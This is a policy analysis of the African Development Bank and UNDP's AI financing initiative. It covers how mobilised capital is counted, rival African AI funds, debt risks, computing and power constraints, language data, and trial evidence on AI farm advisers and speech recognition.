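Currency risk is especially hard to remove. A data centre in Ghana or Kenya might borrow in dollars to buy imported chips, while its customers pay in cedis or shillings. If the local currency loses 20% of its value against the dollar, the company needs 25% more local money to make the same repayment. A first-loss guarantee would compensate the lender after a default but would not help the company avoid one. Borrowing in local currency from local pension funds and insurers would reduce this risk. The Bank has a separate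 programme to invest more of Africa's domestic savings, which may prove as useful to AI projects as anything in the initiative itself.

### How development banks count the money they mobilise

The large multilateral development banks, including the African Development Bank, report private money under shared rules. They count it as direct mobilisation if the bank played an active part in raising it, for example by arranging a group of commercial lenders. The bank needs evidence of its role, such as a signed mandate or a fee. Private money that the bank did not raise counts as indirect mobilisation if it goes into a project the bank also finances. Neither category includes the bank's own loan or money from governments or other public lenders.

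The following example is invented. A company builds a $100 million data centre with money from seven funders:

- The Bank lends $20 million of its own money.
- Commercial banks lend $20 million in a deal that the Bank arranges for a fee.
- The company that will own the centre puts in $25 million.
- A private insurer buys $5 million of shares after learning that the Bank is involved.
- A European DFI lends $15 million.
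- The government contributes $10 million in cash.
- A donor gives a $5 million grant.

Depending on the rule, the initiative could claim anything from $20 million to well over $100 million for this one project.

| Rule | What it includes | Credit to the initiative | Similar projects needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct private mobilisation | The commercial banks' loan | $20 million | 50 |
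| Indirect private mobilisation | The owner's money and the insurer's shares | $30 million | 34 |
| All private mobilisation | Direct and indirect together | $50 million | 20 |
| All money from others | Private money, the DFI, the government and the donor | $80 million | 13 |
| Whole project | Everything, including the Bank's own loan | $100 million | 10 |
| Loose "orchestration" | The whole project and a $60 million power line that the government had already planned | $160 million | 7 |

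Only the first three rows follow the development banks' shared rules for private money. The sponsors said in October that they wanted to direct both public and private capital, so they could reasonably use the fourth or fifth row, as long as they said so. Using the last row would be misleading, because the government was going to build the power line anyway.

Several institutions can also claim the same dollar. If the Bank and the European DFI both reported the full $30 million of indirect mobilisation, adding up their reports would give $60 million. They could avoid this by splitting the $30 million in proportion to their loans, which would give the Bank about $17 million and the DFI about $13 million. UNDP might also want credit if it had paid for the early studies.

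Even a careful count does not show that a bank caused an investment. The company in the example invests $25 million because it wants to own a data centre, and it may have approached the Bank first, but its money still counts as indirect mobilisation. The insurer's $5 million counts the same way, although the insurer invested partly because of the Bank. Direct mobilisation is the most convincing measure, since somebody paid the Bank to find the money, but it leaves out investors whom the Bank reassured without formally recruiting.

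The sponsors have not stated which rule they will use. Once the initiative reached twenty countries, funding ten projects a year would require one from half of them, while funding fifty would require two or three from each, which would be far harder.

### Other African AI funds

The largest of several proposed AI funds for Africa is the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which ministers and officials from 52 countries endorsed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. They declared that it "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money to pay for infrastructure, companies, training and research, according to AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The declaration does not specify who will contribute or how much. If the signatories split the total equally, each would owe over $1.1 billion, far more than the smaller ones could afford. The New Times'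 *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* more cautiously described the fund as an ambition.

Nine months later, the fund was still "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). It had no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable for raising money. A Moroccan official was encouraged that someone had at least worked out the fund's cost.

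There has been more progress on the body meant to guide the fund. The board of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development, formally established an Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). In January, News Ghana still described the council's structure and authority as unclear. Both accounts could be true if the board created the council before settling its powers.

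In the June 2025 report, Bazara Tech proposed a different fund, the Africa AI Growth and Innovation Fund, which was meant to reach a first close of $4 billion by December 2026. No announcement of the fund or its first close had appeared by early that month. A fund within weeks of closing on $4 billion would normally have a manager and some named investors.

The target was probably never realistic. The green infrastructure fund that Africa50 manages is a useful comparison because the Bank also helped to start it. The Bank and its partners announced the wider plan at the UN climate conference in November 2022, hoping to raise $500 million, according to allAfrica. The fund took until August 2025 to reach its first close, at $118 million. Bazara Tech was asking for about 34 times that amount in roughly half the time.

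The green fund also shows that public and philanthropic investors tend to come first. The Bank supplied $40 million of the $118 million as a mix of grants, ordinary shares and junior shares, which take losses before the others do. The other leading investors were German, British and West African public institutions and two philanthropic bodies, according to Africa50's *Alliance for Green Infrastructure in Africa's Project Development Fund*. In such funds, public money is supposed to take the early risk so that commercial investors can follow, but nearly three years after the announcement, the public money was still arriving. At the same pace, the AI initiative would reach its first large commitments in late 2028.

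It is also unclear what a $4 billion fund would invest in. African start-ups raised just over $200 million for AI in the two years to January 2026, according to News Ghana, so the first close alone would have been about twenty times that. Fund managers in this position tend to overpay for the few good companies or put the money into buildings and equipment. More than 83% of the AI start-up funding in the first quarter of 2025 went to Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt. Private investors left to themselves would probably continue to favour these four countries, but the sponsors want to work in twenty.

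Former Bank president Akinwumi Adesina proposed another $10 billion fund in November 2026. The East African Community, a regional bloc, has committed its members to a Regional AI Technologies Fund, which ministers want to help companies get from a trial to the market, iAfrica reported. This aim is more modest than those of the other funds, and it addresses the gap between small grants and bank credit that UNDP described in Senegal.

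| Fund or initiative | Sponsor | Size sought | Money publicly known to be raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | The Bank and UNDP | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | None found |
| Africa AI Fund | Signatories of the Kigali declaration | $60 billion | None found |
| Africa AI Growth and Innovation Fund | Proposed in the June 2025 report | $4 billion at first close | None found |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | Akinwumi Adesina | $10 billion, within a wider $50 billion | None found |
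| Regional AI Technologies Fund | East African Community | Not found | None found |
| AI for Development Initiative | United Arab Emirates | $1 billion | A $1 billion government pledge |
| Green infrastructure fund (not an AI fund) | Africa50, the Bank and partners | $400 million | $118 million at first close in August 2025, and $168 million after CDP and Proparco joined a year later |

Adding up the sizes sought would be misleading, because the funds would approach many of the same donors, DFIs and pension funds, and one large pledge could appear in several totals. The competition could also hurt the initiative, because an investor with money for one African AI vehicle may wait to see which survives. The Bank dealt with this problem sensibly in another field by investing in ATIDI. Marie-Laure Akin-Olugbade, the Bank's senior vice-president, described that investment to G7 ministers as a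 way to strengthen a working institution instead of creating a new mechanism.

### Government debt and relabelled loans

Any part of the $1 billion that governments borrow will add to already heavy debts. African public debt averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress (struggling to make repayments) or at high risk of it, according to Bank figures reported by News Ghana. Some of the governments that endorsed the $60 billion fund were cutting health and education budgets at the same time.

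AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because its benefits can take years to arrive while repayments start much sooner. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* notes that national AI strategies need sustained public investment at a time when budgets are tight and foreign aid is falling. For example, a finance minister could borrow to fund an AI service that advises farmers and leave office before anyone knew whether it raised harvests.

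A government also receives only part of the benefit. The $20 million loan at 6% costs $1.74 million a year. If the government collects 15% of any extra income in tax, people's incomes must rise by about $11.6 million a year to cover the repayments, or by about $4 million on the concessional terms. Incomes would have to rise by more than this for a service used by small farmers, most of whom pay little tax on what they earn. A project that never pays for itself through tax can still be worth doing, as most primary schools are, but the government then has to find the repayments somewhere else.

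Development lenders' partial answer is to use instruments that do not burden the treasury. At the UN General Assembly in September, Akin-Olugbade recommended guarantees, strategic equity, stronger capital markets and blended finance, which combines public or charitable money with commercial investment, according to allAfrica. She was speaking about infrastructure, trade and industry in general, but the same tools would work for a data centre or a company that sells credit software. They would suit software in public clinics much less, because a clinic that treats poor patients for free has no income to share with investors. Government guarantees can also create debt later, since the government must pay when a project fails.

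The projects that need the initiative least are therefore the easiest to fund. A data centre with paying customers can find private money, perhaps with a guarantee. Public clinics and small farmers need grants or cheap loans, which come largely from the African Development Fund and shrinking aid budgets. If the sponsors want to reach $1 billion quickly, they will be tempted to favour data centres.

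Critics could also object that the sponsors may reach the target by relabelling loans that lenders were going to make anyway. Suppose the Bank is already preparing a $100 million broadband loan. It adds $5 million of diagnostic software for clinics along the route and reports the full amount as an AI project. The initiative can claim $105 million, but only $5 million of it is new. The sponsors' statement that the capital "already exists" gives this concern some basis, and nothing they have published so far would prevent such relabelling.

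The sponsors have not addressed this objection directly, but Quaynor's remarks in October suggest a possible reply. In the English version published by UNDP, he promised to "align" public and private capital behind productivity. On this view, the initiative's purpose is to redirect existing money. A broadband loan that includes useful software may do more good than one that pays only for cable, and if so, it matters little that most of the loan was already planned. But in the Bank's French version, carried by allAfrica, he promised to mobilise capital, which sounds more like new money.

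Redirecting existing money is a reasonable aim, but its success should be measured differently from that of raising new money. If lenders redirect their existing budgets, the sponsors should show that the revised projects raise output more than the original ones would have. To support a claim of new money, the sponsors should publish the Bank's digital lending before 2026 and compare later years with it. A list of deals with each funder's share and the date the lender began preparing the loan would largely settle whether the money is new or redirected.

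## The power, computing, data and skills that projects need

An AI service needs electricity, computers, an internet connection that users can afford, and local data, which for a spoken service includes recordings of people speaking the language. It also needs trained people to build it, repair it and judge whether its answers are right. Without these, the initiative's money will achieve little, whether it is new or redirected. Most African countries are short of all of them, but the initiative's intended uses need much less of some than of others.

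### Training, running and renting a model

A project's computing needs depend on what it does with its model, the trained program at the centre of an AI system. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts text, speech or images well. For a leading model, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Fine-tuning takes much less computing, because developers start with an existing model and train it a little further on local examples.

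Running a model means using it, once trained, to answer questions. A project can do this on its own machine if the model's owner lets people download it. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of these models on consumer hardware, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes. Otherwise, the project can pay a company for each use, and a phone or clinic computer sends the question over the internet to the company's data centre.

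The World Bank makes a similar distinction. According to Polity's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), it considers advancing the frontier of AI out of reach for most developing countries in the near term, but warns that buying off-the-shelf products is not enough, because AI works well only if it suits local conditions. The Bank recommends adapting AI to specific problems, and all the uses that the initiative's sponsors listed in October are of this kind.

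| Intended use | Computing it probably needs | What is more likely to hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken advice for farmers | Fine-tuning for local languages, then a rented model or a small server | Speech recordings and reliable farm information |
| Payment and credit tools for traders | Ordinary servers, because credit-scoring models are usually small | Transaction records and digital identity |
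| Quality and maintenance systems in factories | A computer near the production line | Stable power and sensors on old machines |
| Decision support in clinics | A rented model, or a small one on a laptop where the connection is poor | Power, connectivity and time for staff to check the advice |

None of the four projects requires a country to train a large model from scratch. The first needs the most training, but most of the work is collecting good recordings.

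### Electricity and internet access

*Unlocking the Potential*, a paper for the IMF by Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), reports that about half of the people in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable power. Roughly 570 million have no electricity. Some 35 million people gain access each year, but the population grows by almost as many, so the number without power falls by only 5 million a year. At that rate it would take more than a century to connect everyone.

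A connection does not guarantee a steady supply. In the region, 78% of firms report routine outages, which cost them 8.4% of annual sales on average, compared with 5.2% worldwide. Many firms keep generators, including 86% of firms in Nigeria, but generator power usually costs more than grid power. A factory that loses power several times a week will benefit more from a better supply than from maintenance software, which will also stop during outages.

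Clinics and farmers need less power on site, because they can rent a model that runs in a data centre elsewhere. A small solar system can charge a phone or laptop. Off-grid solar provided 55% of the region's new electricity connections from 2020 to 2022, but Schindler and colleagues doubt that it could support large data centres, which need an almost uninterrupted supply.

Data centres could help to pay for new power stations by promising to buy electricity for many years. Schindler and colleagues give the example of a $1 billion campus that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in Kenya, with 100 megawatts of geothermal-powered capacity. But according to an account on allAfrica, the full project would have taken more than half of the country's power, and G42 reportedly wanted state guarantees for it. Kenya produces about 3,000 megawatts, of which 100 megawatts is only around 3%,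 so the estimate of more than half must include a much larger later expansion. The government responded with policy reforms, such as tariffs that encourage heavy users to switch to off-peak hours.

Internet access is also limited. In 2024, 38% of Africans used the internet, compared with 68% of people worldwide. Mobile networks cover about 86% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa, so many people there could get a signal but stay offline. One reason is the price of mobile data. In 2023 a gigabyte cost less than 2% of average monthly income in the cheapest countries and more than 10% in the most expensive. Another reason is a lack of smartphones, which made up only about 55% of the region's mobile connections that year.

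These gaps favour services that work over an ordinary phone call or text message. A farmer calling one needs no data plan or smartphone, because the call reaches a server with its own internet connection. A clinic tool that must send X-ray images needs a much better connection, or a model that works offline.

### Data centres and chips

Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). It has about 160 data centres, or 5.5% of the world's total, so the typical one must be small. Nearly half of those in Sub-Saharan Africa are in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. Most of them serve telecoms and general cloud customers and would need new chips for demanding AI work.

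The shortage of AI chips is worse. Africa has roughly 0.2% of the world's AI computing power, according to an analyst quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap*. tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026) reported that four companies began installing more than 400 Nvidia chips in South Africa in August 2026 for what they call the continent's most powerful AI cloud. This cluster would be small for a leading American AI company.

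Strive Masiyiwa, founder of the pan-African technology company Cassava Technologies, said that the company had bought 12,000 Nvidia chips for sites in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) announced that Cassava would also provide computing to several charities it funds, which work in eight African countries.

Investors were already putting money into AI infrastructure in Africa before the initiative began. Hung (2026) counted 46 announced projects between 2019 and 2025, worth $12.7 billion. That is about $1.8 billion a year, nearly twice the initiative's yearly target, although companies do not always build what they announce. Global data-centre operators, large technology firms and development finance institutions dominated the investment.

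African developers still struggle to get computing. In a survey by Zindi, a network of African data scientists, only 1% had suitable chips on their premises and another 4% could afford to rent them. The other 95% used laptops without such chips or Google's Colab service. UNDP's statistic that 5% of African AI innovators have the computing they need probably comes from this survey. *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution* (Neto, 2025) repeated the statistic at the opening of the AI Hub. Even 5% may be too high, because those who rented could pay only $1,000 a month, enough for two hours a day on outdated chips.

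Payment is another obstacle to renting computing power. Cloud companies usually want an international bank card, but only 4.2% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021 (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, *Take the Train*, 2026). Mobile money is far more common, but few cloud companies accept it. Cloud companies also charge in dollars, so a fall in the naira or cedi raises the bill for a Nigerian or Ghanaian start-up. A bulk contract through a ministry or university could solve the card problem for much less than the cost of a data centre.

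### What a small local site costs

Cassava's project gives a rough idea of construction costs. Schindler and colleagues put the deal at $700 million for 12,000 chips, or about $58,000 per chip. At the same cost per chip, a university would pay about $467,000 to build an eight-chip site, or $93,000 a year if the equipment lasts five years. Adding an assumed $17,000 for electricity and $40,000 for staff each year brings the annual total to about $150,000.

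Eight chips running all year would provide about 70,000 hours of computing. The university pays nearly the same whether or not anyone uses them, whereas a cloud customer pays only for the hours it rents.

| Share of time the chips are in use | Local cost per hour used | Local cost per year | Renting the same hours at $2 | Renting the same hours at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.14 | $150,000 | $140,000 | $280,000 |
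| 50% | $4.28 | $150,000 | $70,000 | $140,000 |
| 20% | $10.70 | $150,000 | $28,000 | $56,000 |

At a rental price of $2 an hour, the local site never becomes cheaper than renting, but at $4 an hour it does once the chips are busy about 54% of the time. These rental prices are assumptions, and real prices vary widely with the type of chip and length of contract. A small site would probably pay more per chip than Cassava, which buys in bulk, and the calculation leaves out backup power. At any likely price, though, a local site saves money only if people use it heavily.

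UNDP has been setting up small sites of this kind through timbuktoo, its programme for young African innovators. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* (2025) describes "compute nodes" that will give start-ups and universities an alternative to expensive foreign cloud services. The nodes are designed to run on renewable power when it is available. From 2020 to 2024 UNDP spent $4.5 million on clean energy systems, which now support digital services and computing in Kenya, Rwanda, Malawi, South Africa, Togo and Zambia.

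UNDP expects the nodes to cut operating costs by up to $600,000 a year, but did not specify how many sites this covers or which costs would fall. Saving the full $600,000 each year would repay the $4.5 million in seven and a half years, not counting the price of the chips. Solar panels last much longer than that, but the chips would probably need replacing before then.

In 2026 UNDP also published *Local AI compute infrastructure in Africa*, a study of six deployments hosted by African countries, probably the same six. It examines what it takes to turn investment in advanced computing into a lasting national capability, focusing on governance and effective use.

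This focus makes sense because the cost of a site depends heavily on use. Chips can sit idle because the power fails, the only technician has left, or nobody has decided who may use them and at what price. Researchers may also lack the training or data to use them productively. The most useful information for each site would be the hours available, the hours used and the reasons for the difference.

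UNDP is training potential users. In December 2026 it brought young innovators from five of the six countries, all except Kenya, to a five-day workshop on building AI solutions (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP Brings Young AI Innovators From Five Countries to Johannesburg*).

### What the AI Hub's start-ups received

The AI Hub has mostly taken the opposite approach, giving African companies access to machines abroad. When it launched in June 2025, the Hub opened applications for a Compute Accelerator Programme, both for companies ready to expand and for those still preparing to do so. The first 130 start-ups got time on Leonardo, a supercomputer run by the Italian computing consortium CINECA, and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon.

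At $2 an hour, each company's equal share of the 1.5 million chip-hours would be worth about $23,000. UNDP did not break the hours down by company when it reported on the programme in June 2026, so some companies may have received far more than others.

One of the start-ups, Crane AI Labs, used Leonardo for work on Luganda, a language spoken in Uganda. UNDP called Crane the first African language technology company to run a model on a European supercomputer. Other companies in the programme have AI systems for farming, health and education. One of them, Chestify AI Labs, makes software that helps read chest X-rays and has screened nearly 50,000 patients. UNDP did not report how much of this work depended on the free computing, and Chestify might well have reached many of those patients without it.

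Borrowed computing suits training and fine-tuning, because a company can send off its data, wait for the result and keep the finished model. It works less well for a service that has to answer calls every day, because the company needs somewhere to run the model after its allocation ends. The Hub's partners are working on this problem. At an event in Bologna in June, Italian and African institutions agreed to work on data centres made of small modules that can cope with unsteady power. An Italian-linked company, Twist, also expressed interest in supplying refurbished phones and laptops for voice services that work offline.

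### Language data and trained people

A spoken service needs recordings from many speakers, with a written transcript of each so that the software can learn which sounds go with which words. The recordings should include different accents, background noise and the vocabulary of the task, because a model trained on radio news may not recognize the local word for a maize pest. Somebody must also test the finished system with new speakers, since it can sound fluent and still misinterpret what they say.

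African languages have far less training data than English or French. By 2025, African Next Voices, one of the larger efforts to collect it, had recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. That averages 500 hours per language, a good start for fine-tuning, but Africa has around 2,000 languages. A country with dozens of languages will have to choose which to record first, and that choice will partly determine who benefits from the initiative.

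The June 2025 report proposed that universities release an open collection of 5 billion tokens in several languages by December 2026. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly 3,000 times as many. The collection could improve an existing model but would be far too small to train a leading one.

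Skilled people are also scarce. About 9% of young people in Sub-Saharan Africa enrol in higher education, compared with about 40% worldwide, and fewer than a quarter of the region's students choose science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Some of the best then go abroad, partly because they cannot get enough computing power at home. The shortage extends to practical trades. UNDP noted in 2025 that most workers who install African data centres come from abroad, and it planned to add vocational courses at its university innovation centres.

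Companies may train more people than the initiative does. Microsoft promised to train one million South Africans in AI and cybersecurity by 2026 and to fund 50,000 technical certifications, according to CIO Africa's *Inside Africa's Push to Bring the AI Era Home*. The training probably includes many short introductory courses, so the number of certifications is a better guide to how many people could maintain a working system.

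The initiative's sponsors have so far concentrated on training officials. In September 2026 they opened free online courses with Google and Apolitical, covering AI fundamentals, leadership and procurement. Stanford University Online and SDA Bocconi, an Italian business school, developed the training. The courses are self-paced, and officials can apply if they work on AI in public services, digital infrastructure, public-private partnerships or innovation in one of the Bank's African member countries.

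The Bank's announcement, carried by allAfrica, gave no target for how many officials should enrol or finish. Self-paced courses often lose most of their students, so completions would be a more useful count than enrolments. The title of the procurement course, "Smarter Procurement with AI", suggests that it may focus more on using AI in general purchasing than on how to buy AI. Google also sells cloud and AI services to governments. Ministries can still accept the free training, but one choosing between Google and a competitor should also get advice from someone else.

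### The goals for December 2026

The African Development Bank (2025) set several deadlines for December 2026 in its June 2025 report, besides the $4 billion first close of its proposed fund. The goals for computing and skills included these three.

| Goal | Who was meant to act | Closest activity so far |
|---|---|---|
| Break ground on two "data embassies" with AI chips, shared between countries | African Union Commission and regional economic communities | The organisers of the February launch listed regional data embassies among the things they expected to fund |
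| Launch a pilot of pooled vouchers for computing time | The same bodies, with computing from private companies | The AI Hub gave 130 start-ups 1.5 million chip-hours |
| Certify the first 5,000 machine-learning engineers | Universities and technical institutes | The sponsors opened introductory courses for officials, which do not train engineers |

The sponsors did not mention any of these goals in the October release. The Bank described the officials' courses as the first step in carrying out the report's recommendations. If so, it had done little by late September about data embassies, vouchers or engineers. The African Union and universities could have acted without the Bank, but they would have had a great deal to do in the remaining three months, so the sponsors probably missed at least the first and third goals.

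The voucher goal was the easiest of the three because it required only a pilot. The report's stretch target, however, was for companies to provide about 50 million chip-hours, enough to run about 5,700 chips continuously for a year. That is 33 times the AI Hub's first allocation and nearly half the yearly capacity of all the chips Cassava says it has bought. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $100 million.

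Vouchers would suit the initiative better than data embassies, at least at first. A start-up can spend a voucher at a local or foreign data centre, and a donor can stop funding vouchers that nobody uses. Spending patterns would also show where demand is high enough to justify a new site. UNDP's partnership with the mobile operators' association GSMA may offer another route. The two agreed in October to work together, with better access to computing as a priority (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*).

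### Building at home or renting from abroad

The sponsors will have to decide how to divide the money between African data centres and services that run on computers elsewhere. UNDP argues that countries without their own computing will "continually pay rent to those who do" and see most of the profit go abroad. Local data centres can also keep services running when an undersea cable breaks or a political dispute interrupts access, according to United Nations University's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots*. The Institute for Security Studies adds that African governments will struggle to control how AI is used without the infrastructure to support it and keep control of their data.

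Resilience is a persuasive reason to host payments and hospital records locally, because a country cannot go a week without them. Speed is a weaker reason. A signal from Africa to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud region and back typically takes 74 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. A farmer is unlikely to notice a delay of less than a tenth of a second, even in the speech services that Manouan and colleagues particularly worry distance will slow, because a language model usually takes longer than that to compose an answer.

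Renting computing power costs less than building a data centre unless the centre is busy, and most new centres will not be busy at first. But renting exposes users to changes in exchange rates every month. A government that builds pays for most of the imported equipment at the start, but if it borrows dollars to do so, it takes on the same risk for the length of the loan. Building also puts more strain on the grid. Schindler and colleagues estimated that if Sub-Saharan Africa had just 0.5% of the world's AI data-centre capacity by 2035, these centres would need about 14 gigawatts, or 10% of the region's generating capacity in 2023.

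The environmental impact of computing depends heavily on its location. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that its Kenyan case would emit 1,964 tons of carbon dioxide a year, while a single computing cluster in India would emit 13,795 tons, because India's grid relies heavily on coal. The study also found that none of its four countries combined the most control over AI with low environmental damage and affordable resources for citizens. Kenya did well on the environment but had only a fraction of the other countries' computing capacity.

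Building a national data centre gives a country less independence than supporters tend to suggest. The centre still needs American chips and software, so the dependence only shifts "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another", as CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts it. The government cannot make Nvidia sell it replacement chips, and Hung's findings on investment suggest that a foreign operator may also own the building. The government can still enforce local law at a data centre on its soil, which is a real gain for sensitive records.

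ICTworks recommends an option between the two, in which African countries own the parts that nobody can take away, such as language data, small models that run on existing phones and shared regional computing, and borrow the most advanced models on terms that let them leave. In August 2026, a United Nations agency also began working with DFINITY, a Swiss-based organisation, on pilots of public services that would not depend on the big cloud companies (Sabin, 2026, *UN agency and DFINITY launch soverign AI pilots for governments*).

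The ICTworks approach fits the initiative's intended uses best. A ministry that owns its speech recordings and can download the model it uses can switch cloud companies if prices rise. It can build later, once it knows how many hours of computing its services need. Lesotho is working out what computing it needs before deciding what to build, according to *Lesotho Is First to Apply UN AI Blueprint* (Whitehead, 2026). The sponsors could ask for the same assessment in each of their first five countries before they finance any chips.

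## What trials show about the uses the sponsors name

A country with all the power, computing and skills it needs could still gain little if the services do not work. In October, UNDP and the Bank called their four intended uses "practical" results but cited no trials of them. The best evidence comes from health care, where researchers in Nairobi found that an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions, but they could not show that patients recovered better. In farming, the first large trials of AI advisers are still running.

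Most of the studies below are randomised trials. Researchers choose by lottery who gets a service, so any later difference between people who got it and people who didn't is probably due to the service.

### How a spoken farming adviser works

Kenya has fewer than one government farm adviser for every 1,000 farmers. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five early services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that let farmers ask a computer instead of an adviser.

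In their example, a bean farmer in Embu County calls and asks in Swahili when to plant. Software transcribes her question and translates it into English. The system then identifies the crop, requests a weather forecast from an outside provider and searches a library of farming documents for relevant passages. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, uses the passages and the forecast to write an answer. The system translates the answer into Swahili and reads it out in a synthetic voice, five to eight seconds after she asked.

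An early mistake affects every later step. If the software transcribes the name of a pest incorrectly, even an excellent model may recommend the wrong treatment.

### How well software understands African languages

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker said. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five models on unscripted speech in 14 African languages. Sahara-v2 had the lowest average error rate, at 23.8%. The researchers work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2, but they tested all five models under the same conditions.

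| Language | Lowest error rate of the five models | Errors in a 20-word question | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 6.6% | 1.3 | Sahara-v2 |
| Swahili | 7.1% | 1.4 | Sahara-v2 |
| Tswana | 14.0% | 2.8 | Sahara-v2 |
| Zulu | 20.2% | 4.0 | Omni CTC 7B |
| Hausa | 26.9% | 5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Yoruba | 27.1% | 5.4 | Sahara-v2 |
| Luganda | 31.5% | 6.3 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Fulani | 35.2% | 7.0 | Sahara-v2 |

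If errors fell at random, a model with a 7% error rate would transcribe about half of all ten-word questions perfectly, and one with a 24% error rate about 6%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably higher. A language model can also often work out what a caller meant from an imperfect transcript.

Sahara-v2 had an error rate of 16% on sentences about farming, but 20% on sentences with numbers and 23% on sentences with names. A misheard number could be dangerous in a question about how much pesticide to mix. The farming figure is also uncertain, because Awobade and colleagues used AI to sort the sentences by topic, and human checkers agreed with only 42% of its labels.

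Models that anyone can download do somewhat worse. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 of them in 39 African languages, and the most accurate had a typical word error rate of about a third. Its error rate for individual characters was only about 10%, so many of the wrong words were nearly right. The most accurate models were also among the slowest, but they would still cost little to run. One of them transcribes 7.5 seconds of speech per second on a single AI chip. If the chip costs $2 an hour and is kept busy, transcribing a ten-second question would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

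Word error rates can exaggerate the problem in languages where pitch changes a word's meaning, because one wrong tone makes the whole word count as wrong. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, reported a word error rate of 79% in Yoruba but a character error rate of about 30%. Tone errors still matter to farmers, because tone can be the only difference between two words.

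On these results, a spoken service looks feasible now in Swahili or Kinyarwanda but risky in Luganda or Fulani, unless newer models do much better. A ministry should test any service with its own farmers, because accuracy in one language is a poor predictor of accuracy in another.

### Text messages and AI advice

The strongest evidence on phone advice comes from trials of text messages that didn't use AI. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combines six randomised trials, run between 2015 and 2019, with 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The messages recommended certain fertilisers and lime, which makes acidic soil better for maize. They raised the share of farmers who followed the recommendations by about two percentage points.

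The effect on purchases faded after one season, though repeating the messages helped sustain it. Adding details about local soil made no measurable difference, and neither did a phone call from a field officer in the one trial that included it. These results are a reason for caution about AI services, whose main selling point is tailored advice. But an AI adviser answers questions that farmers choose to ask, and those answers may hold their attention better than a detailed message they did not request.

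Fabregas and colleagues estimated that a large text programme would return about $46 for every dollar spent. They did not measure harvests, and used other research on how the inputs affect maize to make the estimate. They also mention two earlier trials of texts to Kenyan sugar cane growers. Yields rose in one, but the other showed no statistically significant effect.

Texts are hard to beat on cost. At the 2020 Kenyan price of under $0.003 each, ten messages cost about $0.03 per farmer. If two farmers in a hundred change what they do, that comes to $1.50 for each one who changes. An AI phone service that cost $2.40 per user a year would cost more than that even if every user followed its advice. To justify the price, its advice would have to be worth more to each farmer, for instance by saving a crop from a pest that no scheduled message mentioned.

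As of early December 2026, no completed African trial appears to have measured how an AI adviser affects yields or income. The existing evidence is mostly from surveys. The research firm 60 Decibels interviewed more than 800 users of the services that Collis and colleagues describe, and found them more satisfied than users of other digital farm services. However, the survey had no comparison group, and 30% of those interviewed had a degree or similar qualification, a far higher share than among farmers in general. A third said the information was not easy to understand. Half of those who had not acted on the advice said they lacked money or could not get the inputs.

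Another approach is to have a person check the advice before the farmer sees it. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian service in which government advisers verify answers drafted by AI. Most of the 36 farmers surveyed estimated that it had saved most of their crop, but this result is self-reported and the sample is tiny. They trusted the answers more when they knew that an adviser had checked them. Such checking is hard to extend to many farmers. If an adviser serves 1,000 farmers who each ask one question a month, spending five minutes on each answer would take 83 hours a month, or about half of a full-time job.

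Better evidence should start to arrive in 2027. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a registered trial of Farmer.Chat, an AI adviser built by the non-profit Digital Green. The trial randomly assigned 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, to four equal groups, which get the app, a motivational video, both or neither. It should include about 3,000 farmers and runs until March 2027. Its main outcomes are farmers' knowledge, decisions and use of recommended practices. Yields and income are secondary outcomes, so the trial may be too small to detect a modest change in harvests.

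A related trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), runs until January 2028. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* is under way in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria, with plans to measure yields and profit margins. Every farmer in that study can use the AI tool, so the results will probably show which form of AI advice works best, but not whether AI advice is better than none.

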